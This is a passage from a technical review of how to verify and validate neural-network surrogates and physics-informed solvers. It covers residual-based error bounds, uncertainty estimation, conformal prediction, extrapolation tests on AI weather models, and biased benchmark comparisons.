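where the double bars measure the size of a difference over the whole domain. The first part is what the architecture cannot represent, the second is what the finite data leave undetermined, and the third is what the optimizer failed to find. For a surrogate, u is the simulator's answer, so the simulator's own mesh error comes on top. For a physics-informed network, the "data" are the points at which training checks the equation.

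Universal approximation theorems prove that a large enough network has suitable weights, but they limit only the first part, ‖u − u₁‖, and do not limit the other two. The required size can also be impractically large. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) quotes a guarantee for general operators in which the size grows as ε^(−ε^(−C)), where ε is the permitted error and C depends on the problem. If C = 1 and constants are ignored, an error of 10% requires a size of 10¹⁰, and an error of 5% requires about 10²⁶.

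*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) proves that the error from learning with limited data can stay large even when a network could represent the operator almost exactly. The result concerns the class of all operators that networks of modest size can represent well. No learning method can guarantee that its root-mean-square error across this whole class falls faster than about 1/√N with N training examples, however easily networks represent the operators. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many simulations. For the worst error over a set of inputs, no method can guarantee a rate equal to any negative power of N.

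These are worst cases, and real surrogates often do better. One reason may be that a particular equation has more structure than an arbitrary operator. Another is that researchers often generate their training inputs from a few parameters. *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) proves that, for one type of network and sufficiently smooth operators, the error falls as a power of the number of training examples. The power depends on how many independent ways the inputs can vary. A convergence rate measured on cars with 16 adjustable shape parameters may therefore be too optimistic for cars whose shapes vary more freely.

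Nobody has a comparable theory for the third part. Training lowers a loss that usually has many local minima, and *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024) notes that the usual methods cannot guarantee reaching the lowest one. *Scientific Machine Learning through Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2022) lists the optimization error as unknown. When fitting a polynomial, by contrast, a computer can find the best coefficients almost exactly with a linear calculation.

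### Substitutes for mesh refinement

Jakeman and colleagues recommend verifying a model on simple test problems and then on realistic ones, which leads to several practical tests. Manufactured solutions still work for a physics-informed network, because its loss contains the equation and can include the extra source term they require. *Stochastic analysis of heterogeneous porous material with modified neural architecture search* (2020) used two kinds of manufactured solution to test such a network on flow through porous ground. However, passing is weaker evidence for a network than for a simulator, because a simulator runs the same code on the manufactured and real problems, while a network has to be trained again for the real one, and that training may fail.

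Jakeman and colleagues also suggest generating artificial data from a network with random weights and checking whether a second network trained on that data recovers the first one's predictions. If the two networks have the same architecture, the first part of the error is zero because suitable weights exist. Any remaining error must come from the data or the optimizer.

In a convergence study, the engineer varies the amount of training data and the size of the network and plots the error on separate test cases. *Law-Invariant Operators for Stochastic Mechanics* (2026) includes one for a surrogate that predicts the response of a vibrating or loaded beam clamped at both ends, with three training runs at each setting. More training data cut the average error over the whole field from 1.20% to 0.32%. The paper also used the surrogate to estimate the probability, about 1%, that the middle of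 the beam would bend past a set limit. The error in that estimate fell only from 0.32 to 0.20 percentage points, still about a fifth of the probability itself. A safety engineer would care about the second error, so a convergence study needs to measure the error in the quantity on which the decision depends.

In *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026), every type of surrogate converged faster when the input fields were smoother. An engineer who runs a convergence study on smooth fields will therefore overestimate how fast the surrogate converges on rough ones.

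Retraining a network from different random seeds gives some information about the optimizer. If two runs give drag coefficients of 0.30 and 0.32, at least one is wrong by 0.01 or more. Close agreement is less informative unless the modeller also redraws the training data, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake.

Conservation laws and symmetries provide checks that need no reference solution. In steady flow through a pipe, as much fluid must leave as enters, and a mirror-image car in a head-on wind should have a mirror-image pressure field. An answer that fails such a check is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a network that predicted no flow anywhere would also conserve mass. If the designer has built the law into the network, passing the check is no evidence of accuracy.

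Building in such laws can still make a network more stable, especially when each output becomes the input for the next step. If each step adds an error of 0.1% and old errors neither grow nor shrink, the total after 100 steps is at most 10%. If the system also magnifies old errors by 5% per step, the total can reach about 260%. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) cites work in which a network stayed stable for 1,000 steps of turbulent flow after its developers enforced conservation of energy and of enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. A stable network can still predict eddies in the wrong places.

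### From a small residual to a small error

Physics-informed networks allow a more direct check, because anyone can put the network's answer back into the equation. Write the problem as Au = f, where A is a linear operator that includes the boundary conditions. The residual r = f − Aû measures how badly the answer violates the equation. Since f = Au,

r = Au − Aû = A(u − û)

A stable problem is one in which A has an inverse of finite size, so that u − û = A⁻¹r and

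‖u − û‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖

The error in the network's solution is at most ‖A⁻¹‖‖r‖ and at least ‖r‖/‖A‖, where A is the operator and r is the residual. Calculating these bounds doesn't require the true solution, but it does require knowing or estimating ‖A‖ and ‖A⁻¹‖.

A small residual permits a large error when ‖A⁻¹‖ is large. For example, the equations x = 1 and 0.001y = 0.001 have the solution x = y = 1. The answer x = 1, y = 0 leaves a residual of only 0.001, but y is wrong by 1. Here ‖A⁻¹‖ is 1,000, so the bound allows an error of 1. A long, thin beam behaves similarly, because a tiny unbalanced force can bend it a long way.

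The bound also fails if the residual is small only at the points where it was checked. Andersen and Matsubara found this in trained networks, and *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple artificial example. The equation is u = 0 on a line, and the proposed answer is zero at evenly spaced points but rises steeply to 1 between them. The residual at those points is exactly zero, but the largest error is 1 however many points there are. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, for any finite set of sampled points, adding a smooth bump between them can change the answer by any amount without changing the loss.

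Ruling out such bumps requires knowing how sharply the network can vary. *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2020) bounds the total error using the stability of the equation, the training error and the error from estimating an average residual from a finite sample. This sampling error depends on how smooth the residual is, so the bound is weak for a network that oscillates between the sampled points. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that the networks converge to the true solution if their slopes stay below a fixed limit as the residual is driven to zero on an increasingly dense set of points.

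The residual and the error also need matching measures of size. The usual loss averages the squared residual over the domain. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) point out in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* that this average does not, in general, track the error in the measure natural to the equation. For an elastic body, that measure is based on the body's stored energy.

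### Certified bounds in practice

Recent work has used these inequalities to calculate error limits for particular networks. Mukherjee and colleagues used software to compute an upper limit on the residual over the entire domain, including the points between samples, and multiplied that limit by a stability constant for the equation. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) derives upper and lower limits on the error of networks that solve ordinary differential equations, which describe change in time only.

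| Problem | Work | Actual error | Guaranteed limit | Limit ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson's equation on a square | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0018 | 0.0040 | 2.2 |
| Elastic deformation of a square | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0106 | 0.0155 | 1.5 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, mildest setting | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00031 | 0.017 | 54 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffest setting | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0012 | 0.23 | 190 |
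| Outward spiral, new bound | Huseynov and colleagues | 0.0386 | 0.0601 | 1.6 |
| Outward spiral, older type of bound | Huseynov and colleagues | 0.0386 | 22.7 | 590 |
| 96 quantities decaying at different speeds | Huseynov and colleagues | 0.000000012 | 0.000065 | 5,500 |

The best limits are close enough to the true error to be useful. The loose ones mostly come from stiff problems, in which some processes run much faster than others. The type of bound matters a great deal for the spiral, because the older type assumes that errors grow at the fastest rate at which the equation can change the difference between two nearby states. That rate includes rotation, which changes the direction of the difference but not its size. Huseynov and colleagues' bound leaves rotation out and gave a lower limit of 0.033 on the spiral's error, so an engineer who needed an error below 0.03 could reject the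 network without knowing the true solution.

These are all small textbook problems. Certifying the residual for Poisson's equation took 45 minutes, whereas a conventional program can solve that problem in seconds. The exact solution peaks at about 0.05, so an error guaranteed to be at most 0.004 could still be 8% of the peak. For nonlinear equations, Huseynov and colleagues' error limits hold only while both the true and the predicted states stay inside a region that the user has checked in advance.

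### Keeping a conventional solver in the loop

An engineer who cannot certify the network can use it only to supply the initial guess for a conventional solver, as in *NOWS*. A network can also supply a preconditioner, a transformation of the equations that helps the solver converge in fewer steps. In both cases the solver's stopping rule determines when the answer is good enough, and the engineer can verify the result by refining the mesh as usual. If a nonlinear problem has several solutions, a bad guess can still lead the solver to the wrong one.

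Using a network's output as a solver's initial guess saves less work than replacing the solver with the network. Suppose a solver cuts the residual tenfold every 10 iterations, so that reducing it by a factor of 10⁸ takes 80 iterations. A network whose guess has 1% of the usual initial residual saves 20 of them, or a quarter of the work. The engineer still has to build the mesh and maintain the solver.

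For processes that unfold in time, running the solver periodically can stop the network's errors from building up. If a solver step takes as long as 100 network steps and replaces every twentieth network step, the calculation runs about 17 times faster than the solver alone, compared with 100 times for the network alone. Correcting more often makes the result safer but slows the calculation.

A solver can also check an answer without replacing it. Ernst and colleagues compute the proper measure of the residual by solving an auxiliary problem on a simple shape, such as a square around a complicated part, which avoids meshing the part itself. In their first test, on a disc, the plain version gave an upper limit on the error that was about 100 times the true error. Adding a term that suppresses the auxiliary solution outside the disc brought the limit as close to the true error as they wished.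 But the auxiliary problem has its own mesh error. In a second test, with 128 divisions along each side of the square, the computed limit fell as much as 20% below a fine-mesh reference value. With 512 divisions the shortfall was under 1%, but the check then had about 260,000 unknowns.

Anwer and colleagues convert the network's output into values Û on a finite-element mesh, where the equation becomes a matrix system KU = b. For any point of interest, one extra solve gives a vector g, and multiplying g by the residual b − KÛ gives the exact difference between the converted network value and the finite-element value. They tested this on a jet-engine bracket under 256 load combinations, with 28 quantities for each. All 7,168 intervals contained the finite-element answer. Evaluating a load took 0.086 seconds, while a fresh solve took 15.9 seconds.

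The method is fast because it reuses g for every load on the same bracket. But in a linear problem like this one, multiplying g by the loads b gives the finite-element value directly, and the network's guess cancels out. The intervals in the bracket test cover only the difference from the finite-element solution, so the mesh error still needs a separate estimate. Anwer and colleagues claim no advantage over a direct solve for a single linear problem. They consider the network more useful when an exact correction would take too much computation, or in nonlinear problems, where its answer provides a starting point for the error calculation.

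## Validation and uncertainty: does the prediction match nature?

Only measurements can show whether a simulator, or a network that imitates it, accurately describes the real object, and measurements also have errors. VVUQ 20, ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, provides a short calculation for separating a model's error from the uncertainty around it.

### Comparing a simulation with a measurement

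Call the simulated value S and the measured value D. Their difference is the comparison error, E = S − D. It mixes the error from wrong or missing physics, which is what the engineer wants to know, with errors from the mesh, the inputs and the measurement:

E = δ(model) + δ(numerical) + δ(input) − δ(measurement)

Nobody knows the last three errors exactly, but an engineer can estimate how large each is likely to be. If they are independent, the squares of these estimates add up:

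u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

Suppose a program predicts a drag of 104 newtons on a test body and the wind tunnel measurement is 100. The engineer estimates an uncertainty of 1 newton from the mesh, 2 from inputs such as the air speed, and 2 from the force balance. Then E = 4 and u_val = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the model error is probably between 1 and 7 newtons, and the program's physics overpredicts the drag. How probable this is depends on how the three uncertainties are defined. Kirsch and colleagues, who applied the standard to their aerofoil, use 95% intervals. If the same figures were standard deviations, the 95% range would be about twice as wide, from −2 to 10 newtons, and the physics might be exactly right.

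A comparison error smaller than u_val doesn't mean the model is good. If the team used a worse force balance, with an uncertainty of 10 newtons, u_val would rise to about 10 newtons and exceed the error of 4. The model would be no more accurate, and the engineer would know less about its accuracy. The team therefore also needs a tolerance for the error, preferably set before the test.

### Adding a surrogate

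When a neural surrogate replaces the simulator, the surrogate's difference from the measurement equals its difference from the simulator plus the simulator's difference from the measurement.

| Surrogate's prediction | Surrogate − simulator | Simulator − measurement | Surrogate − measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| 100 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

In the first case, the surrogate's prediction is 6 newtons too high, but a test on simulated data, which is how researchers usually score surrogates, would reveal only the 2-newton difference from the simulator. In the second case, the surrogate exactly matches the wind tunnel measurement because two 4-newton errors cancel. The errors have different causes, so they need not cancel for the next shape, where the surrogate might be 4 newtons above the simulator and 8 above the measurement. More training would also worsen the match by moving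 the surrogate's prediction toward the simulator's 104 newtons, which would puzzle a team that had trusted the agreement.

A validation report on a surrogate therefore needs all three comparisons. Comparing the surrogate with new simulator runs requires no new experiments, so it can cover the whole range of intended use. Comparing the simulator with measurements shows how much error the surrogate inherits, but only where somebody has done the experiment. Comparing the surrogate directly with measurements shows the total error, and is the only comparison available where nobody has run the simulator. The report should give the signed differences under the same conditions. If it gives only their average sizes, say 2 newtons for the first comparison and 4 for the second, the average total error could be anything from 2 to 6 newtons.

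The surrogate also adds a term, u_surr, to the sum of squares. If it is 2 newtons, u_val rises from 3 to 3.6.

### The aerofoil test

Kirsch and colleagues made these comparisons for the lift and drag of the NACA 0012 wing section. They simulated the flow at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million, on meshes of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million elements. They trained the network on 90% of the simulated cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits. The network matched the simulator very closely, with a typical error of about 0.0006 in a lift coefficient that reaches about 1 at the steepest angles.

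The team then estimated every uncertainty except the one from the inputs. For the mesh, it used the grid convergence index, which multiplies the error estimate from Richardson extrapolation by a safety factor. The factor is 1.25 if the observed order of accuracy is within 10% of the theoretical order, and 3 otherwise. The resulting uncertainty was generally below 0.01 for lift and 0.001 for drag. For the measurements, the team used the scatter between repeated wind-tunnel readings, which was 0.004 for lift and 0.0002 for drag.

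The surrogate network was trained 100 times, which gave three to seven predictions at each angle. The gap between the largest prediction and the average was nearly always below 10%. This gap is a rough measure, because the largest of seven values tends to be further from the average than the largest of three.

The network's error against wind-tunnel measurements was below 20% over most of the range, except for lift near zero angle, where the lift is close to zero. This error followed the simulator's closely, so most of it came from the simulator. At some angles the network was closer to the measurement than the simulator was, because its own small error happened to offset some of the simulator's. Kirsch and colleagues also tested the network at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had wind-tunnel data but no simulations. It did about as well there as at the other three Reynolds numbers.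 This is useful evidence about how the network handles gaps in its training data, but not about conditions outside the range of that data, because 4 million lies between 2 and 6 million.

Most of the wind-tunnel measurements fell outside the uncertainty bands. One likely reason is the missing input term, since turbulence in the oncoming air, for example, can affect lift and drag. Another is that u_val deliberately leaves out the error in the physics, which the comparison is meant to reveal. An engineer who wants a range for a real wing has to add the model error to the band or correct for it. Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the surrogate for its known bias. That correction is itself a small model fitted to wind-tunnel data, so it needs testing at conditions not used in the fit. The team's follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an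 Aerodynamics Application*, covers a wider range of conditions and holds out several points to check an estimate of the surrogate's error and uncertainty.

### How a network can report its own uncertainty

Training a network many times is one of several ways to estimate u_surr. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) review the main ones for reactor engineers in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*. They list five reasons why a learned model may be wrong: noisy data, gaps in the data, use outside the range of the data, an unsuitable architecture, and randomness in training. Engineers can often estimate the numerical, input and measurement uncertainties separately with a physics-based model, but with a network they can usually estimate only the combined effect. Wu and colleagues also found that most nuclear studies that used a surrogate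 to calculate a physical model's uncertainty left out the surrogate's own uncertainty.

Engineers often use a Gaussian process, which is not a neural network, as a surrogate, and it shows most clearly where an error bar can come from. The modeller assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, with a correlation ρ that falls as the inputs move apart. Suppose that, before any simulation, the output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One simulation then gives the value y. At another input, the prediction is ρy, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). This is 0.44 when ρ = 0.9 and almost 1 when ρ = 0.1, where the engineer has learned next to nothing from the simulation. The error bar widens away from the data, as it should, but how fast it widens depends on the assumed correlation. If the real output varies faster than the modeller assumed, the bar is too narrow. Jakeman and colleagues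 recommend Gaussian processes for problems with few inputs and little data, because the calculation becomes impractical for large data sets unless the modeller uses approximations.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts. Each network predicts a mean, and a standard deviation that represents noise in the data. The combined variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If three networks predict 102, 104 and 106, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total variance is 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 and the standard deviation is 1.9. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), also in the VERaiPHY series, treats the first part as aleatory uncertainty and the second as epistemic. The epistemic part shrinks when the networks agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

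Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one network. Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting, in which the software switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Normally all the neurons are on when the network makes a prediction. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software keeps switching some off at random, runs the same input many times and uses the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. This takes little computation, but the spread depends on what share of the neurons the modeller chose to switch off.

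A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, so its predictions are distributions too. The modeller starts with broad distributions for the weights, and the data narrow them according to Bayes' rule. The exact calculation is impossible for a network of useful size, so the software looks for the best fit among simpler distributions, and the reliability of the error bars depends on how good that approximation is.

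Wu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 points generated from a known curve. They made the noise ten times larger in the middle of the range than at the ends, so they knew how wide the uncertainty bands should be. Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process that assumed constant noise both gave bands of almost constant width. The deep ensemble's band followed the changing noise well, but the Bayesian network's followed it only slightly.

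At SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa, staff measure the neutrons along each fuel assembly by irradiating a copper wire. Three kinds of neural network predicted these measurements closely, but the ensemble's 95% bands were the narrowest and dropout's the widest. They can't all be exact 95% bands for the same measurements. Counting how many new measurements fall inside each network's bands would show which is closest. The historical data also covered only about 100 of the 600 millimetres through which the control rods can move, so good bands within that range would be little evidence of good bands outside it.

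### An interval with a guarantee

Conformal prediction works with any model and comes with a proof that its intervals contain the right answer at the stated rate. Haußmann and colleagues contrast it with ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks, whose error bars researchers have to check by experiment. Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier use of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering.

In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the engineer divides the data into a training set and a calibration set. After fitting the model to the first, the engineer calculates the size of its error on each of the n cases in the second. A new case will also have an error, which nobody knows yet. Suppose the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Then the new error is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1, the second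 smallest, and so on up to the largest. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is therefore

k/(n + 1)

For a coverage of 1 − α, the engineer takes the smallest whole number k that is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), and puts an interval of plus or minus the k-th smallest of the n errors around every new prediction. Ties between errors can only raise the coverage.

With 99 calibration cases and a coverage of 90%, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 newtons and the network predicts 106, the interval runs from 103 to 109. The proof assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, how large the network is or how well it was trained, though a bad network gets a wide interval. The engineer needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 95% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval, which is a lot if each case is a wind-tunnel test.

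The guarantee covers only the kind of data in the calibration set. If those 99 cases were simulations, the interval from 103 to 109 is a range for the simulator's output. It contains the simulator's value of 104 but not the wind tunnel's 100. To get an interval for the real drag, the engineer has to calibrate with measurements.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. If the interval always contains the answer in the 80% of cases that are easy, but only half the time in the 20% that are hard, overall coverage is 90%. A designer who works only on the hard cases gets 50%. Wu and colleagues describe a refinement in which a second model predicts the size of the error at each input and the interval's width is adjusted to match. On their artificial curve, this worked well when the second model was a set of decision trees and less well when it was a neural network, which predicted the errors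 poorly.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in engineering, because people build models to try things that nobody has tried. If the errors follow a bell curve and new conditions double every error, an interval built for 90% coverage contains the true value only about 59% of the time. If the new conditions instead shift every prediction up by 3 newtons, the half-width of the example interval, coverage falls to about 50%. For the car surrogates, an interval calibrated on the original family would be nearly useless for the other kinds of car. The assumption also fails when a search picks the new case because its prediction looked good.

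The engineer cannot tell from the calculation that this has happened, because it uses only the old errors. Haußmann and colleagues point out that most other methods are also calibrated only when new data come from the same source as the training data, and that whether the error bars grow when the source changes depends on the method. A team can recalculate the interval from measurements made under the new conditions if it can make enough of them.

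### Taking away the strongest storms

Jakeman and colleagues point out that data usually become scarcer as conditions approach those of real use. When engineers have to use a network outside the conditions in which they tested it, they need to know whether what it learned from mild cases also holds for severe ones. Weather forecasting offers unusually good evidence on this, because networks trained on decades of past weather now compete with the best physics-based forecasts and can be tested against new extremes as they occur.

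Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as input. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The team removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Because low pressure marks a strong storm, this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. As a control, the team made a training set of the same size by removing other samples at random. Two further sets left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The team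 trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

The team tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. For each storm, they started every network from 51 slightly different initial states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set. Networks trained on the full data forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength, and the control networks did about the same. Networks trained without strong tropical storms failed, because their predicted storms stopped deepening at around 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the fully trained networks went below 970 hectopascals, while none from the networks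 trained without strong storms went below 980.

These results count against relying on ensembles to detect extrapolation. The forecasts came from five random starts and 51 initial states, the kinds of variation an ensemble uses to estimate uncertainty, yet they agreed on a moderate storm. Across the 20 storms, a few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem either, because the deprived networks matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms.

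Networks trained without the strong tropical cyclones of just one ocean did much better in that ocean than networks trained without any strong tropical cyclones. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. They had evidently learned something from cyclones in other oceans. The training data also contained many storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not make up for the missing cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. The relationship between wind and pressure also differs between the two types.

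Sun and colleagues also found that, near the centre of a cyclone, the forecasts did not respect the balance of forces that holds in a real one. The fully trained networks did no better than those trained with some data withheld, so adding the balance to the training might not cure the failure. The team expects other weather networks to behave the same way because they learn similarly, but it tested only FourCastNet, which takes comparatively little compute to train.

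### The argument over record weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) examines every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place broke its record for heat, cold or wind for the month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. Three leading AI networks were mostly more accurate than the physics-based forecast of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on ordinary days, but less accurate on records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if each network had a soft upper limit. The team concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

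Two groups replied in October 2026, arguing that part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecaster. The three networks each give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures have an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and an ideal forecaster predicts 38 °C. On days above 40 °C, the average temperature is about 41 °C, so the forecast is on average 3 degrees too low. On days above 42 °C, it is 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin because the analyst picked the days after seeing the outcome. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran a second test on days when the forecast itself broke the record, and the physics-based model still performed better.

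A fairer test is whether a forecast gives a record a realistic probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer networks that, like ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, produce many possible forecasts. Three days ahead, the networks' probabilities for heat records in 2022 scored 24% and 21% better than the ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for one network and 11% to 21% for the other. A standard statistical correction lowered the ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but its probabilities remained less accurate than the networks'.

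Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four such networks with the same ensemble, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the networks scored 18% to 34% better than the ensemble at the level of the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better at a level two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes above it. The second figure is weaker evidence for extrapolation than its size suggests, because the heat reached that level in only 28 cases. Much of the advantage came from days without a record, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often. On the 28 real cases, at least two of the networks did worse than the ensemble when the team scored the whole forecast. Results for wind were mixed.

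Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the ranking of forecasts can depend on the reference data. For the records of 2020, the single-forecast networks had smaller temperature errors than the physics-based forecast when measured against ERA5, on which they had trained, but larger errors when measured against ECMWF's own analysis. Neither reference is an exact record of the weather. In the terms of VVUQ 20, D has its own error, which a model under test may share, so D and the model's result may not vary independently. Weather stations would be a more independent reference, and Wessel and colleagues report that station observations confirm their results for heat.

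Neither reply repeats the experiment with the missing storms. Both tested networks that had trained on every extreme in the historical data, and weather that sets a record in one town may be ordinary in another. The replies are good evidence that the newer networks can forecast local records, at least for heat, but they don't show how the networks perform when the training data contains no comparable event from anywhere.

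Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, who also ran the storm experiment, drew this distinction in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), a study of the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Two of three networks still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The team attributes this to "translocation", or learning from similar storms elsewhere, and found no evidence that the networks had extrapolated from weaker storms. The evidence for translocation is less direct than in the earlier experiment, because the team did not retrain these larger networks from scratch without the similar storms, which would have cost too much.

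Newer work on cyclones suggests that some weaknesses blamed on extrapolation come from the data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best network forecast a storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak. They note that ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, so a network trained on it does too, much as the aerofoil network reproduced its simulator's errors. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and now forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models. That improvement still came from learning from examples of strong storms, rather than from extrapolation.

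### Recognising a case outside the range

A check that rejects a prediction when any input falls outside the range of the training data can mislead, as the weather studies show. Before the Dubai storm, wind and humidity were each high but within their historical ranges for the area. Their combination was new and carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north. Checking one variable at a time would have missed this, though the better networks handled the storm anyway. In the withheld-storm experiment, a check on pressure over the whole globe would have found nothing unusual, because storms outside the tropics had reached the same values, yet the forecasts failed. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the training data contained events driven by the same physical process, which someone who knows the subject has to judge.

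Engineers can also copy the design of the storm experiment. To test whether the aerofoil network would be accurate beyond 10°, the team could train it on angles up to 6° and compare its predictions at 8° and 10° with simulations it already has. This would take seconds of computing, whereas each of the 25 weather networks took about a week on four processors. If the predictions were poor, the team would have a strong reason not to use the network beyond 10°. Good predictions would be weaker evidence that it works there, because at steeper angles the air begins to separate from the wing and lift stops rising in proportion to the angle. A network trained and tested only up to 10° would have little chance to learn that.

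## What benchmark scores show and miss

A team that holds back the runs at 8° and 10° is testing its own network for its own purpose. Most published evidence about neural models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with known answers that anyone can use to score a model. A typical score is the average error in one quantity over a set of cases, compared with the scores of rivals. The choice of quantity, cases or rivals can make a model look better than it will be in use, often without anyone intending it.

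### How an average hides the worst case

Two hypothetical surrogates predict the peak temperature of a brake disc, and a benchmark tests them on 100 stops. Ninety-nine are ordinary, and one is an emergency stop at the bottom of a mountain road.

| Surrogate | Error on each ordinary stop | Error on the emergency stop | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 °C | 150 °C | 3.5 °C |
| B | 5 °C | 5 °C | 5 °C |

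Surrogate A has the lower average error, but an engineer who wants to know whether the disc will crack needs B, because only the hottest stop matters. The ranking also depends on the kind of average. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 15 °C for A and 5 °C for B. Reporting the largest error would also reveal A's weakness, but only because the test included an emergency stop.

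Some errors show up only across many cases. Grosso and colleagues describe a network that generates the energy deposits particles leave in a detector. Each deposit may look realistic even if the network produces some kinds too often and others too rarely. A physicist who relied on it could announce a particle that doesn't exist or miss one that does. A benchmark for such a network has to compare whole distributions.

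### Weak rivals

Claims about a machine-learning solver's speed depend heavily on which conventional solver it is compared with. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a conventional solver's. They excluded papers on weather and climate, and those on physics-informed networks, which researchers already knew were slower than conventional solvers at this task. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the conventional solver.

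McGreivy and Hakim checked these 76 claims against two rules. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be efficient for the equation in question. The first rule matters because a conventional solver can also trade accuracy for speed. On a two-dimensional grid, doubling the cell size leaves a quarter of the cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so a run can take about an eighth of the time. Comparing a less accurate network with the fine-grid solver that produced its training data ignores the speedup that the solver could get from a coarser grid.

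Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, two were doubtful, and 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran ten of the comparisons with a stronger conventional solver, which beat the network in seven.

| Learned method and problem | Original claim | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
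| DeepONet (another neural operator), a substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned flow solver, two-dimensional flow | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Learned solver for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first case, the stronger solver matched the network's accuracy with a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, using a more elaborate formula within each cell. The solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor while the network ran on a graphics processor, so the hardware may explain some of the network's remaining sevenfold advantage.

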